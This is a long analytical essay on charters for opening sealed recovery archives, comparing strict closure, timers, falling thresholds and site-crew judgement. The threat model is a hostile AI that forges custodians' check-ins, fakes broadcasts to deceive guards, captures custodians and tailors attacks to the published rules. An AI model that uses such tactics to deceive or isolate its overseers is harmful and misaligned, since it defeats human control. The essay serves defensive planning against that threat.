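British prime ministers can make the decision themselves and leave it in a safe. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The commander may open the letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide instead, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026). When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

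Nobody has published a British prime minister's letter to the commanders of nuclear submarines. Scholars generally describe four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, follow an ally's orders, or let the commander decide. Arms Control Wonk (2007) traces one version of the list to an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" who spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence told a journalist that it held no information on the options, as Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*. Only the fourth option is fallback local authority in the full sense, because the other three leave the commander to carry out someone else's decision.

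Even with the other options, the commander has to judge whether the country has been destroyed, and the public knows the checks for this only in outline. The most famous is whether the submarine can still pick up the BBC's *Today* programme. Business Insider quotes Hennessy as saying that its absence for a few days "is regarded as the ultimate test". The crew mostly has to rely on listening, because transmitting could reveal the submarine's position. The reference article *Letters of last resort* adds that Britain's earlier Polaris submarines carried a separate letter from the fleet's commander, to be opened first, with the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Accounts of the present submarines do not mention such a letter.

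Listening for a broadcast would work less well for an archive than for a submarine. An enemy trying to make a submarine commander open the letter would have to silence a national broadcaster for days, which is hard to do without a real attack. But an AI trying to keep an archive shut could keep the broadcasts going with synthetic presenters, and staff listening in a remote building might never notice.

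Sealed orders can also go out of date. According to Naval Gazing (2026), a submarine that left shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997 carried John Major's letter, and nobody could replace the letter during the patrol. Instructions in an archive might be decades old when somebody reads them.

### Antidotes behind a local seal

The United States gives state and local officials much more freedom with CHEMPACK, a programme that places sealed containers of nerve-agent antidotes around the country. Authorised officials can open the containers without asking the federal government. CDC, the US public health agency, considered the national stockpile's 12-hour response time too long for a chemical attack. ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, says there are now 1,974 containers, mostly in hospitals and fire stations, and that more than 90% of the population is within an hour of one.

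In North Carolina, the hospital or other facility that holds a container of antidotes may break the seal itself once it determines that a nerve agent has been released, according to NCEMA's *North Carolina CHEMPACK Program Overview* (2023). People who move the antidotes must record who has them, and afterwards they ask the state how to return or dispose of them.

The threshold for opening has fallen. Under CDC terms from 2004, states agreed to authorise it only when a release threatened the public health security of the community. Since March 2012 one patient has been enough, according to Upstate Medical University's *Chempack, MERC and SNS (DIS M-23) Policy Executive Summary*. The break-even rule supports this change, because opening wrongly mostly wastes medicine, while wrongly staying shut can kill people within minutes or hours.

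CHEMPACK is therefore a good model for an archive's published software but a poor one for its signing keys. Someone might fake an emergency to steal the keys, whereas hardly anyone would do that to steal an antidote. Archive staff would also have to assess the state of computers around the world, without the direct evidence that doctors get from a patient's symptoms.

Kern County Public Health's *Kern County OA CHEMPACK Deployment Protocol* (2015) sets stricter conditions for opening a container than for moving it. With approval, officials may move a sealed container closer to an event as a precaution if the new site has the required storage controls. An archive's staff might similarly be allowed to move sealed computers away from a flood or a riot long before they were allowed to use them.

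### What people at the site can see

A clock can only measure how long the custodians have been silent, but a guard may also know that one of them visited last week, that the nearest hospital has no power, or that the strangers asking for the software arrived before anyone should have known about the emergency. People can also release only part of the archive. They could copy the manuals and leave everything else sealed, or lend one clean computer to an engineer they have known for years.

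The value of this judgment depends on what the archive contains. Suppose that when the custodians stop responding, opening the archive would help in half of cases. Suppose also that staff wrongly refuse in 10% of the cases where opening would help, and that an attacker fools them into opening it in either 20% or 60% of the cases where opening would do harm. The table compares the expected losses, in invented units.

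| Contents | Loss from wrongful closure | Loss from wrongful opening | Always stay shut | Always open | Staff decide, fooled 20% | Staff decide, fooled 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published software | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Clean computers | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Signing keys | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 2.75 |

Letting staff decide helps most with the clean computers, where it remains the best choice until the attacker can fool staff 90% of the time. For published software, opening without asking staff would be slightly better, because their mistaken refusals do more harm than their caution prevents. For signing keys, staying shut is better if the attacker can fool staff more than 10% of the time.

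### What an AI could make them believe

That makes the chance of deception the main uncertainty, and there are good reasons to expect it to be high. The staff may be four or five people whom the custodians hired to look after a building. If the networks are down, they may learn about events outside only from a radio and a few visitors. Like the crew in Perimeter's bunker, they would have to make an enormously important decision with very little information, and the AI might control most of that information.

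An attacker could impersonate a custodian ordering the archive open, a government announcing the end of the emergency, or staff assuring worried custodians that everything at the site is normal. The maintainer who refused an agent's code in AISI's July test could argue about it in public, but a guard with one radio would have fewer chances to check a story. There is little direct evidence on how well isolated people would resist a capable AI over several weeks, so any figure is a guess.

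The staff work in one place, so an attacker with human helpers could coerce them by threatening them or their families together, without having to convince them of anything. Honest staff might also open the archive too early out of fear. Feaver and Geers describe the pressure on commanders to "use them or lose them" when an enemy was about to destroy their weapons. Guards who expected looters by morning might feel similar pressure over the computers in the vault.

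The attacker can also exploit the return of authority. In theory, predelegated power goes back to the president as soon as reliable communications are restored, but Feaver and Geers expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. At an archive, a message that the custodians are back and that staff should close the vault might be genuine or might come from the AI. If staff obey every such message, the attacker can shut the archive at will, but if they ignore them all, the real custodians cannot stop a mistake.

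When several sites decide separately, their decisions are likely to be inconsistent. If each of five sites independently has a 10% chance of opening wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and one is enough to leak a secret that all five hold. For published software, this independence is an advantage, because if each site has a 70% chance of opening when it should, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. A forged broadcast that reached every site would remove this independence and might open them all at once.

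### Safeguards that need no outside message

A two-person rule protects better against dishonesty than against deception. PTI's one-in-a-million figure depends on each person's dishonesty being independent of everyone else's. If three guards must agree and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that all three are fooled is 0.1%. If they hear the same forged voice together, it could be close to 10%. The rule still works without outside messages if the guards gather evidence separately, for example by going to different towns and writing down what they find before they talk to each other. PTI lets nobody hold more than one trusted role and keeps auditors out of the groups that control the key. An archive could go further and require one approval from someone in the nearest town who does not work at the site.

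Requiring physical evidence before opening the archive is the most dependable of these safeguards, provided staff collect it themselves. The charter should list things an ordinary person can check on foot, because staff cannot investigate a network they have no reason to trust. The safeguard could still fail if an AI caused a real blackout or took over quietly.

Sealed paper instructions also keep working, since nobody can change them over a network. The custodians can use them to tell staff to disregard any order that arrives by radio, telephone or screen, whoever appears to be giving it. The Polaris arrangement suggests two envelopes, an outer one with the conditions for opening and an inner one with the key. Keeping the conditions secret makes it harder for an attacker to stage them, but it also prevents staff from rehearsing. Feaver and Geers describe a similar dilemma about how much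 of a predelegation policy to publish, since some openness helps deterrence but too much helps the enemy defeat the system. The archive's custodians could publish the general rule and seal a few details, such as which towns the guards must visit. They would also have to replace the envelopes every year or two, while they can still meet.

Tamper-evident records can limit the harm from a wrongful opening, though they cannot prevent it. Davies explains that ICANN's main concern is undetected access, because it can replace the root key once it knows that someone has broken in. IANA's policy also requires staff to treat a new key as compromised, and never put it into use, if they lose track of who has handled it on its way to a site. Survivors who find a broken seal on an archive could likewise distrust that copy and compare it with another site's, although a broken seal helps less when recovery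 plans have leaked.

ICANN's films and live streams would be weak evidence after an AI takeover. Numbered seals, the drilled metal and a paper account signed by hand by each witness would be harder to forge from a distance. But someone trustworthy has to survive to examine them, and guards who expect no custodian to return have little reason to fear an inspection. The staff could partly remedy this by leaving copies of the signed account with several neighbours each time they open a compartment. The people who depend on the archive could then question the staff the same week.

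## The four rules compared, and ways to combine them

Suppose the archive has nine custodians and a quorum of five, and that "silence" means fewer than five of them are checking in. Under strict closure, the archive stays shut throughout the silence, which may last for ever. The timer opens the archive to anyone after 180 days of silence. The falling threshold starts at five and drops by one for every 60 days of silence until it reaches two. The site crew may open the archive after 30 days of silence. The table gives the day the archive opens, counting from the start of the silence.

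| What happens | Strict closure | 180-day timer | Falling threshold | Site crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven custodians die and two survive | Never | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 30 |
| An AI isolates seven and has captured the other two | Never | Day 180 | Day 180, by the attacker's two | Day 30 |
| All nine die and an AI forges their check-ins | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| An outage silences everyone for 45 days | Stays shut | Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens wrongly on day 30 |

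If seven custodians die, the two survivors have only two of the five shares they need, so under strict closure they can never open the archive. Under the timer or the falling threshold, they can get in on day 180, but the timer also opens the archive to anyone else who is waiting. With the falling threshold, more survivors could get in sooner, three on day 120 and four on day 60. A lone survivor could never use this rule, because the threshold never falls below two. The dates for the timer and the crew would stay at day 180 and day 30 in all these cases, although day 30 is only the earliest day the crew may act.

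If an AI has isolated seven custodians and captured the other two, the dates are the same as if the seven had died, because the rules count check-ins and approvals, which are missing in either case, but different people may get in. The timer admits anyone who is there when the archive opens, and the attacker has known the date for months. The crew might give the software to real survivors or to the attacker's helpers. The falling threshold gives the worst result, since on day 180 only the attacker's two custodians can use it. A floor of three would stop them, but it would also permanently lock out two honest survivors. If the AI prefers the archive shut, its two custodians can decline to open it.

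When the AI forges check-ins, the archive stays shut under all four rules, but the forgeries make a difference only under the timer and the crew. Strict closure and the falling threshold would keep it shut anyway, because no living custodian has a share to use. To keep the archive shut under the timer or the crew, the AI has to imitate at least five custodians in every check-in period. If it imitated only four, the archive would open on day 180 or day 30.

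A 45-day outage lasts longer than the crew's 30 days but ends before the threshold first falls on day 60. Outages can last much longer. Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet soon after the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28, 2026. Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reported on the 37th day that the restricted domestic network was still working, so Iranians could reach local websites but hardly anything abroad. Zaikova's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* reports that access began to return on May 26, after 88 days.

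If an archive abroad had depended on five custodians in Iran, they could have been silent for 88 days while alive and able to meet each other. The crew could have opened the archive on day 30. The threshold would have fallen to four on day 60, which would not have opened the archive by itself, and the timer would still have had 92 days left when the silence ended. Drafters can prevent this particular false alarm by choosing no more than four of the nine custodians from any one country. They could also make the crew wait 90 days, but then survivors of a real disaster would wait three times as long.

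### Closure or contents

The table shows roughly the least an AI would have to do to keep the archive shut (an attack on liveness) or to get its contents (an attack on safety).

| Rule | To keep the archive shut | To get the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Strict closure | Remove five custodians | Capture five custodians |
| 180-day timer | Remove five and forge one check-in each period | Silence five for 180 days and reach the door first |
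| Falling threshold | Remove eight, or remove five and forge one check-in each period | Capture two and silence at least three others for 180 days |
| Site crew | Remove five and forge one check-in each period, or deceive the crew | Silence five for 30 days and deceive the crew |

To keep the archive shut under any of the three default-open rules, an AI only has to forge one check-in on top of what it would already have to do under strict closure. Unless check-ins are hard to forge, these rules give survivors little protection against such an AI, though they still help after an ordinary disaster.

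The rules differ much more if the AI wants the contents. Capturing five vetted people is a different task from silencing five people for a month and lying to a few guards. Under the falling threshold, the two captured custodians can stay silent, so the attacker has to silence only three more to start the countdown. But the four loyal custodians still in contact could open the archive themselves on day 60 and move its contents, so a careful attacker would isolate them as well.

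The AI can choose its attack after reading the charter. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) observes that, in security generally, defenders design their measures with particular attackers in mind, while attackers design attacks against the particular measures they find. A rule's average failure rate is therefore misleading. If a rule fails against 60% of forgeries and 10% of attempts at isolation, an AI that knows this will use forgery and succeed 60% of the time, not the average of 35%.

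An AI is more likely to want the signing keys than the published software, so drafters should mainly ask how easily it could get the keys and how easily it could keep the software locked away.

### Would a secret rule help?

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives a general argument against hiding the charter, even if the AI's advantage comes from reading it. In Bier's model, a defender divides resources among several targets, and an attacker strikes the one with the largest expected gain. A defender who announces the defences does at least as well as one who keeps them secret, because the defender can always choose the same defences that would have been best in secret. Often the defender does better, because an attacker who sees that the most valuable target is well protected may choose a less damaging one or give up.

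Strict closure removes an AI's motive for killing custodians to get the signing keys, but only if the AI knows the rule. If the rule is secret, an AI might kill them because it guessed the rule wrong.

Bier also describes cases where secrecy is useful. An air marshal cannot be on several flights at once, so an airline with too few marshals does better to hide which flights have one. Attackers may also be unsure which target is valuable. An archive could exploit this with a decoy site that appears to hold the keys, but survivors might waste weeks travelling to it.

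*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, gives a small example in which hiding resources works better than announcing them. A police station has either one or two patrols, with equal probability, to protect three districts. An unopposed attack gains the attacker 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. A patrol in the attacked district reduces both the gain and the loss to zero.

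If the police openly have two patrols, their best plan is to cover A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. The attacker can then expect 1.5 from any target, which is one-eighth of 12 at A or B and three-quarters of 2 at C. If the police disguise one patrol, the attacker sees only one and cannot tell whether there is a second. Attacking A or B now looks worth 3 on average, because a station with one patrol leaves each of them open half the time, while a station with two can cover both. That is more than the 2 available at C, so the attacker ignores C, and police with two patrols lose nothing because they can cover both A and B.

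The result changes if the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in C. Secrecy still gives them an expected gain of zero, but announcing both patrols gives them 0.5 because they can draw the attacker to C. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy tends to be better when one side's gain is close to the other's loss. This is probably the case for a hostile AI and the survivors, at least over software that the survivors need and the AI wants to keep from them.

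Unlike police officers, who know where their own patrols are, survivors may not know a secret rule. Suppose six people know it, and each has an independent 30% chance of being reachable after a disaster and a 10% chance of being captured beforehand. Survivors then have an 88% chance of being able to reach someone who knows the rule, and there is a 47% chance that the attacker has learned it. With three people, the chances are 66% and 27%. Secrecy therefore locks out some survivors while still giving the attacker a fair chance of learning the rule.

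An attacker can also learn by testing. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) point out that attackers often probe a system several times before a successful attack, whereas some results that favour secrecy come from single-round games. An AI could cut off a few custodians for a week and watch whether the guards prepare to open the vault.

Drafters would do better to hide something survivors do not need to know, such as the existence of extra custodians. Suppose the charter names nine custodians but three more people secretly hold shares, and any five of the twelve can open the archive. An attacker who removes five of the nine believes that no quorum remains, but seven people can still open it. The three unlisted custodians know their own role, so they can come forward when the others call a meeting. As in the police example, a clever attacker may suspect that they exist and remove more people to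 be safe. The drafters also have to vet them without revealing their names.

### Leaving the rule to chance

A random rule lets drafters publish the odds but hide the outcome, which is common practice in security. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes attackers who watch long enough to learn how often guards visit each place but must plan before they know where the guards will be that day.

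An archive could draw the length of its timer at random and seal the result inside the clock, so that an attacker would not know when to have people at the door. But random timers help an attacker who is prepared to wait. In the earlier example, where enough check-ins have a 5% chance of getting through each week, the attacker has a 26% chance of keeping custodians silent for 26 weeks. If the timer is instead equally likely to last 13 weeks or 39, the average delay is the same, but the attacker's chance rises to 32%, because the short timer adds more to it than the long one takes away. Half the time, survivors of a real disaster would also wait three months longer.

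Drafters could instead leave it to chance whether the archive opens at all. Suppose an AI values the contents at 10 and expects to lose 6 by removing the custodians, mainly through the risk of discovery. If their removal always opens the archive, the AI has a net gain of 4. If it opens the archive only half the time, the AI has an expected net loss of 1 and should leave the custodians alone. However, if a disaster kills the custodians, the survivors have a 50% chance of finding the archive permanently shut.

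The AI must also believe the odds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that guards can make a random plan credible because they choose again every day and build a reputation, but only if the attacker sees their choices over time. An archive, however, may open once in a century. Drafters could roll dice in public and seal the result in front of witnesses, but the attacker would still have to trust that nobody opened the clock afterwards and changed it.

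The drafters also cannot be sure that the AI has seen the odds set by a random rule. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that this uncertainty often does not matter when an attacker can strike only one target, because under certain conditions a plan that is best against an attacker who has observed it also works against one who has not. That can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, and a capable AI could attack custodians, guards and clocks together. For a single archive, a fixed and public rule is probably better than a random one.

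### A delay that custodians can cancel

A false alarm does less harm if a custodian can stop the opening before it happens. Password managers already offer something similar. In Bitwarden's *Request & Grant Emergency Access*, a trusted contact asks for access to someone's account, and the system grants it automatically after a waiting period unless the owner logs in and refuses.

Suppose the site crew must announce an opening on day 30 and then wait another 30 days, during which any custodian can cancel it. In the 45-day outage, the custodians regain contact on day 45 and have 15 days to cancel the opening. If seven custodians have died, the two survivors let the period run out and the archive opens on day 60. In the comparison, the extra month prevents the one wrongful opening caused by an ordinary outage.

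It does much less against isolation. The seven isolated custodians cannot cancel because they do not know about the announcement or cannot answer it, and the two captured custodians cancel only if the attacker wants them to. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes cancellable bitcoin withdrawals as "inherently an online security model" because they need a "watchtower", a program that stays connected and watches for withdrawals. The watchtower can alert the owner or start the recovery process itself. For an archive, an automatic watchtower might protect an isolated custodian, but it would also keep cancelling after that custodian had died.

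The lock must also detect a genuine cancellation. Zhang and colleagues rejected a simple design in which a protected processor sends a challenge and times the reply itself. Anyone controlling the processor's network connection could delay the reply, and the processor has no reliable clock. They also worried that an attacker could give the processor a false copy of the public record that omitted the reply. At an archive, a custodian who has no network access but can travel could cancel in person, so the waiting period should allow for the longest journey a custodian might need to make.

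If any one custodian can veto an opening, an attacker needs to capture only one to keep the archive shut. If each of the nine has a 10% chance of being captured, the attacker has a 61% chance of controlling at least one. Requiring two cancellations reduces the attacker's chance of blocking an opening to 23%, but it also makes it harder for loyal custodians to stop a mistaken opening. If each custodian has a 30% chance of being reachable, the chance of stopping one falls from 96% to 80%. These figures assume that each custodian's chance is independent of the others'. An attacker who deliberately isolated the custodians could reduce the 80% to almost nothing.

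Drafters also have to decide what happens after a cancellation. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) describes a vault whose owner can return the money to it every time a thief starts a withdrawal, so even a thief who has stolen both of the owner's keys never gets the money. An archive with the same rule could stay shut for ever if one captured custodian kept cancelling. If each custodian could cancel only once, for 30 days, two captured custodians could delay the opening by at most 60 days. Nine loyal custodians could delay it by 270 days, which should give five of them time to meet and change the rule.

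Attackers have already exploited people's wish to cancel a false request. In October 2025 the password manager LastPass warned customers about emails claiming that a relative had uploaded the customer's death certificate and requested access to their passwords. The link to cancel the request led to a fake site that asked for the customer's master password (LastPass, 2025). A forged announcement that an archive was about to open could also trick frightened custodians into revealing their key shares. Each custodian should therefore cancel with a separate credential that has no other use. Similarly, the bitcoin vault's recovery key can only send money back into the vault.

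### Harmless contents first

The crew's wrongful opening in the 45-day outage matters little if all they can release is published software. A staged charter lets them do this early and requires more time, evidence or approvals for the rest. Using the earlier estimates of harm, one charter might look like this:

| Stage | What becomes available | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film copies of software and manuals, and two clean computers | 30 days of silence and the crew's agreement |
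| 2 | The remaining clean computers | 90 days of silence, physical evidence and no cancellation |
| 3 | Recovery plans | At least three custodians, after 120 days of silence |
| 4 | Signing keys | At least four custodians, after 60 days of silence |

The stages need not open in order, so four surviving custodians could reach the keys before the crew could release the remaining computers.

Two computers belong in stage 1 because software on film is of little use without a clean machine to run it. If the archive holds twenty computers, a false alarm puts only a tenth of them at risk. Survivors also need to check that software is genuine, which they can do without the signing keys. Each signing key has a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot make them, so the crew can safely release the public keys with the software.

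Gruetzemacher recommends that computers return to service in a "safe mode" after an incident, so that people can run diagnostics until they verify that the threat is gone. Survivors could use the first two computers for this work while the others stay sealed. The crew could also limit what people do with the contents, much as Bitwarden lets an account's owner give an emergency contact either view-only access or full control. For example, they might let visitors copy the film at the site but not remove the original.

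Staging works well in the isolation case because on day 30 the attacker may get only public software and two computers. But the early opening reveals where the archive is and lets the attacker study the crew before trying for the more valuable compartments. The keys and plans might be safer at another site.

### Evidence that shortens the wait

Looking for physical evidence of a disaster could have prevented the crew's mistake in the 45-day outage, since they would have found the shops open and the power on. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get round. A guard who walks to the next town relies on such a limit, although an AI could still cause a real blackout there.

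Requiring such evidence keeps the archive shut in any real disaster that does not produce it. The charter could instead open the archive after 30 days of silence if there are physical signs of disaster, and after 180 days if there are none. Suppose again that 90% of real disasters produce the signs, that an attacker can fake them 5% of the time, and that isolation has a 5% chance of failing each week.

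| Condition for opening | Survivors' wait in a real disaster | Attacker's chance of opening it by isolating custodians |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of silence | 30 days | 80% |
| 180 days of silence | 180 days | 27% |
| 30 days of silence and physical signs | 30 days in 90% of disasters, never in the rest | 4% |
| 30 days with physical signs, 180 without | 45 days on average | 29% |

The rule in the last row cuts the average wait by three-quarters compared with the plain 180-day timer, and gives the attacker only two more percentage points. It suits clean computers, which survivors need soon and would not want locked up for ever. Requiring both silence and physical signs is better for contents where wrongly opening the archive would be much worse than wrongly keeping it shut. Neither rule opens the archive quickly during a quiet takeover, and forged check-ins would still stop both from opening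 it.

### Archives with different defaults

Drafters who can afford several archives can give each a different default. Suppose they build three, one under strict closure, one with a 180-day timer and one that its crew may open. If seven custodians of each die, survivors can get the software from the crew's archive on day 30. If the crew wrongly opens its archive during the 45-day outage and somebody spoils the contents, the other two archives still have clean copies.

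Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of forcing open the strict archive, 10% for the timer archive and 20% for the crew archive. Suppose the chances of keeping them shut when survivors need them are 40%, 15% and 10%, respectively. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.02% chance of forcing all three open and a 0.6% chance of keeping all three shut, so the software is very likely to remain both intact and available.

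A secret stored in all three archives is much less safe, because opening any one of them reveals it. The chance that at least one opens wrongly is 29%. The drafters could store the secret only under strict closure, or encrypt it and give each archive one share of the key, with any two shares needed to read it.

| Where the secret is | Chance that the attacker gets it | Chance that survivors cannot get it |
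|---|---|---|
| In all three archives | 29% | 0.6% |
| Only in the strict archive | 1% | 40% |
| Split, with any two archives needed | 2.3% | 10% |

For signing keys, a wrongful opening might be nine times as bad as a wrongful closure. On that assumption, splitting the key has the lowest expected loss, about 0.31 times the loss from a wrongful closure, compared with about 0.49 times for the next best option and 2.6 times for storing the key everywhere.

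The advantage disappears if all three archives depend on the same nine custodians. An AI that isolated those nine could get one share from the crew's archive on day 30 and another from the timer's on day 180, which would be enough to read the secret. Each archive therefore needs its own custodians and its own way of receiving check-ins, which means finding and vetting 27 people instead of nine.

More archives would protect the software further but give the attacker more places to look for secrets. In Bier's model, as the number of equally valuable targets grows, defending each one stops being worthwhile, because it is unlikely to be attacked but costs just as much to protect. Bier also shows that strengthening one target can divert attacks to another. Drafters could use both results by putting published software in hundreds of libraries with little protection and keeping shares of the signing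 keys at a few well-guarded sites. An attacker diverted from those sites to a library would find only software that anyone can read, and would have to destroy or alter hundreds of copies to keep it from the survivors.
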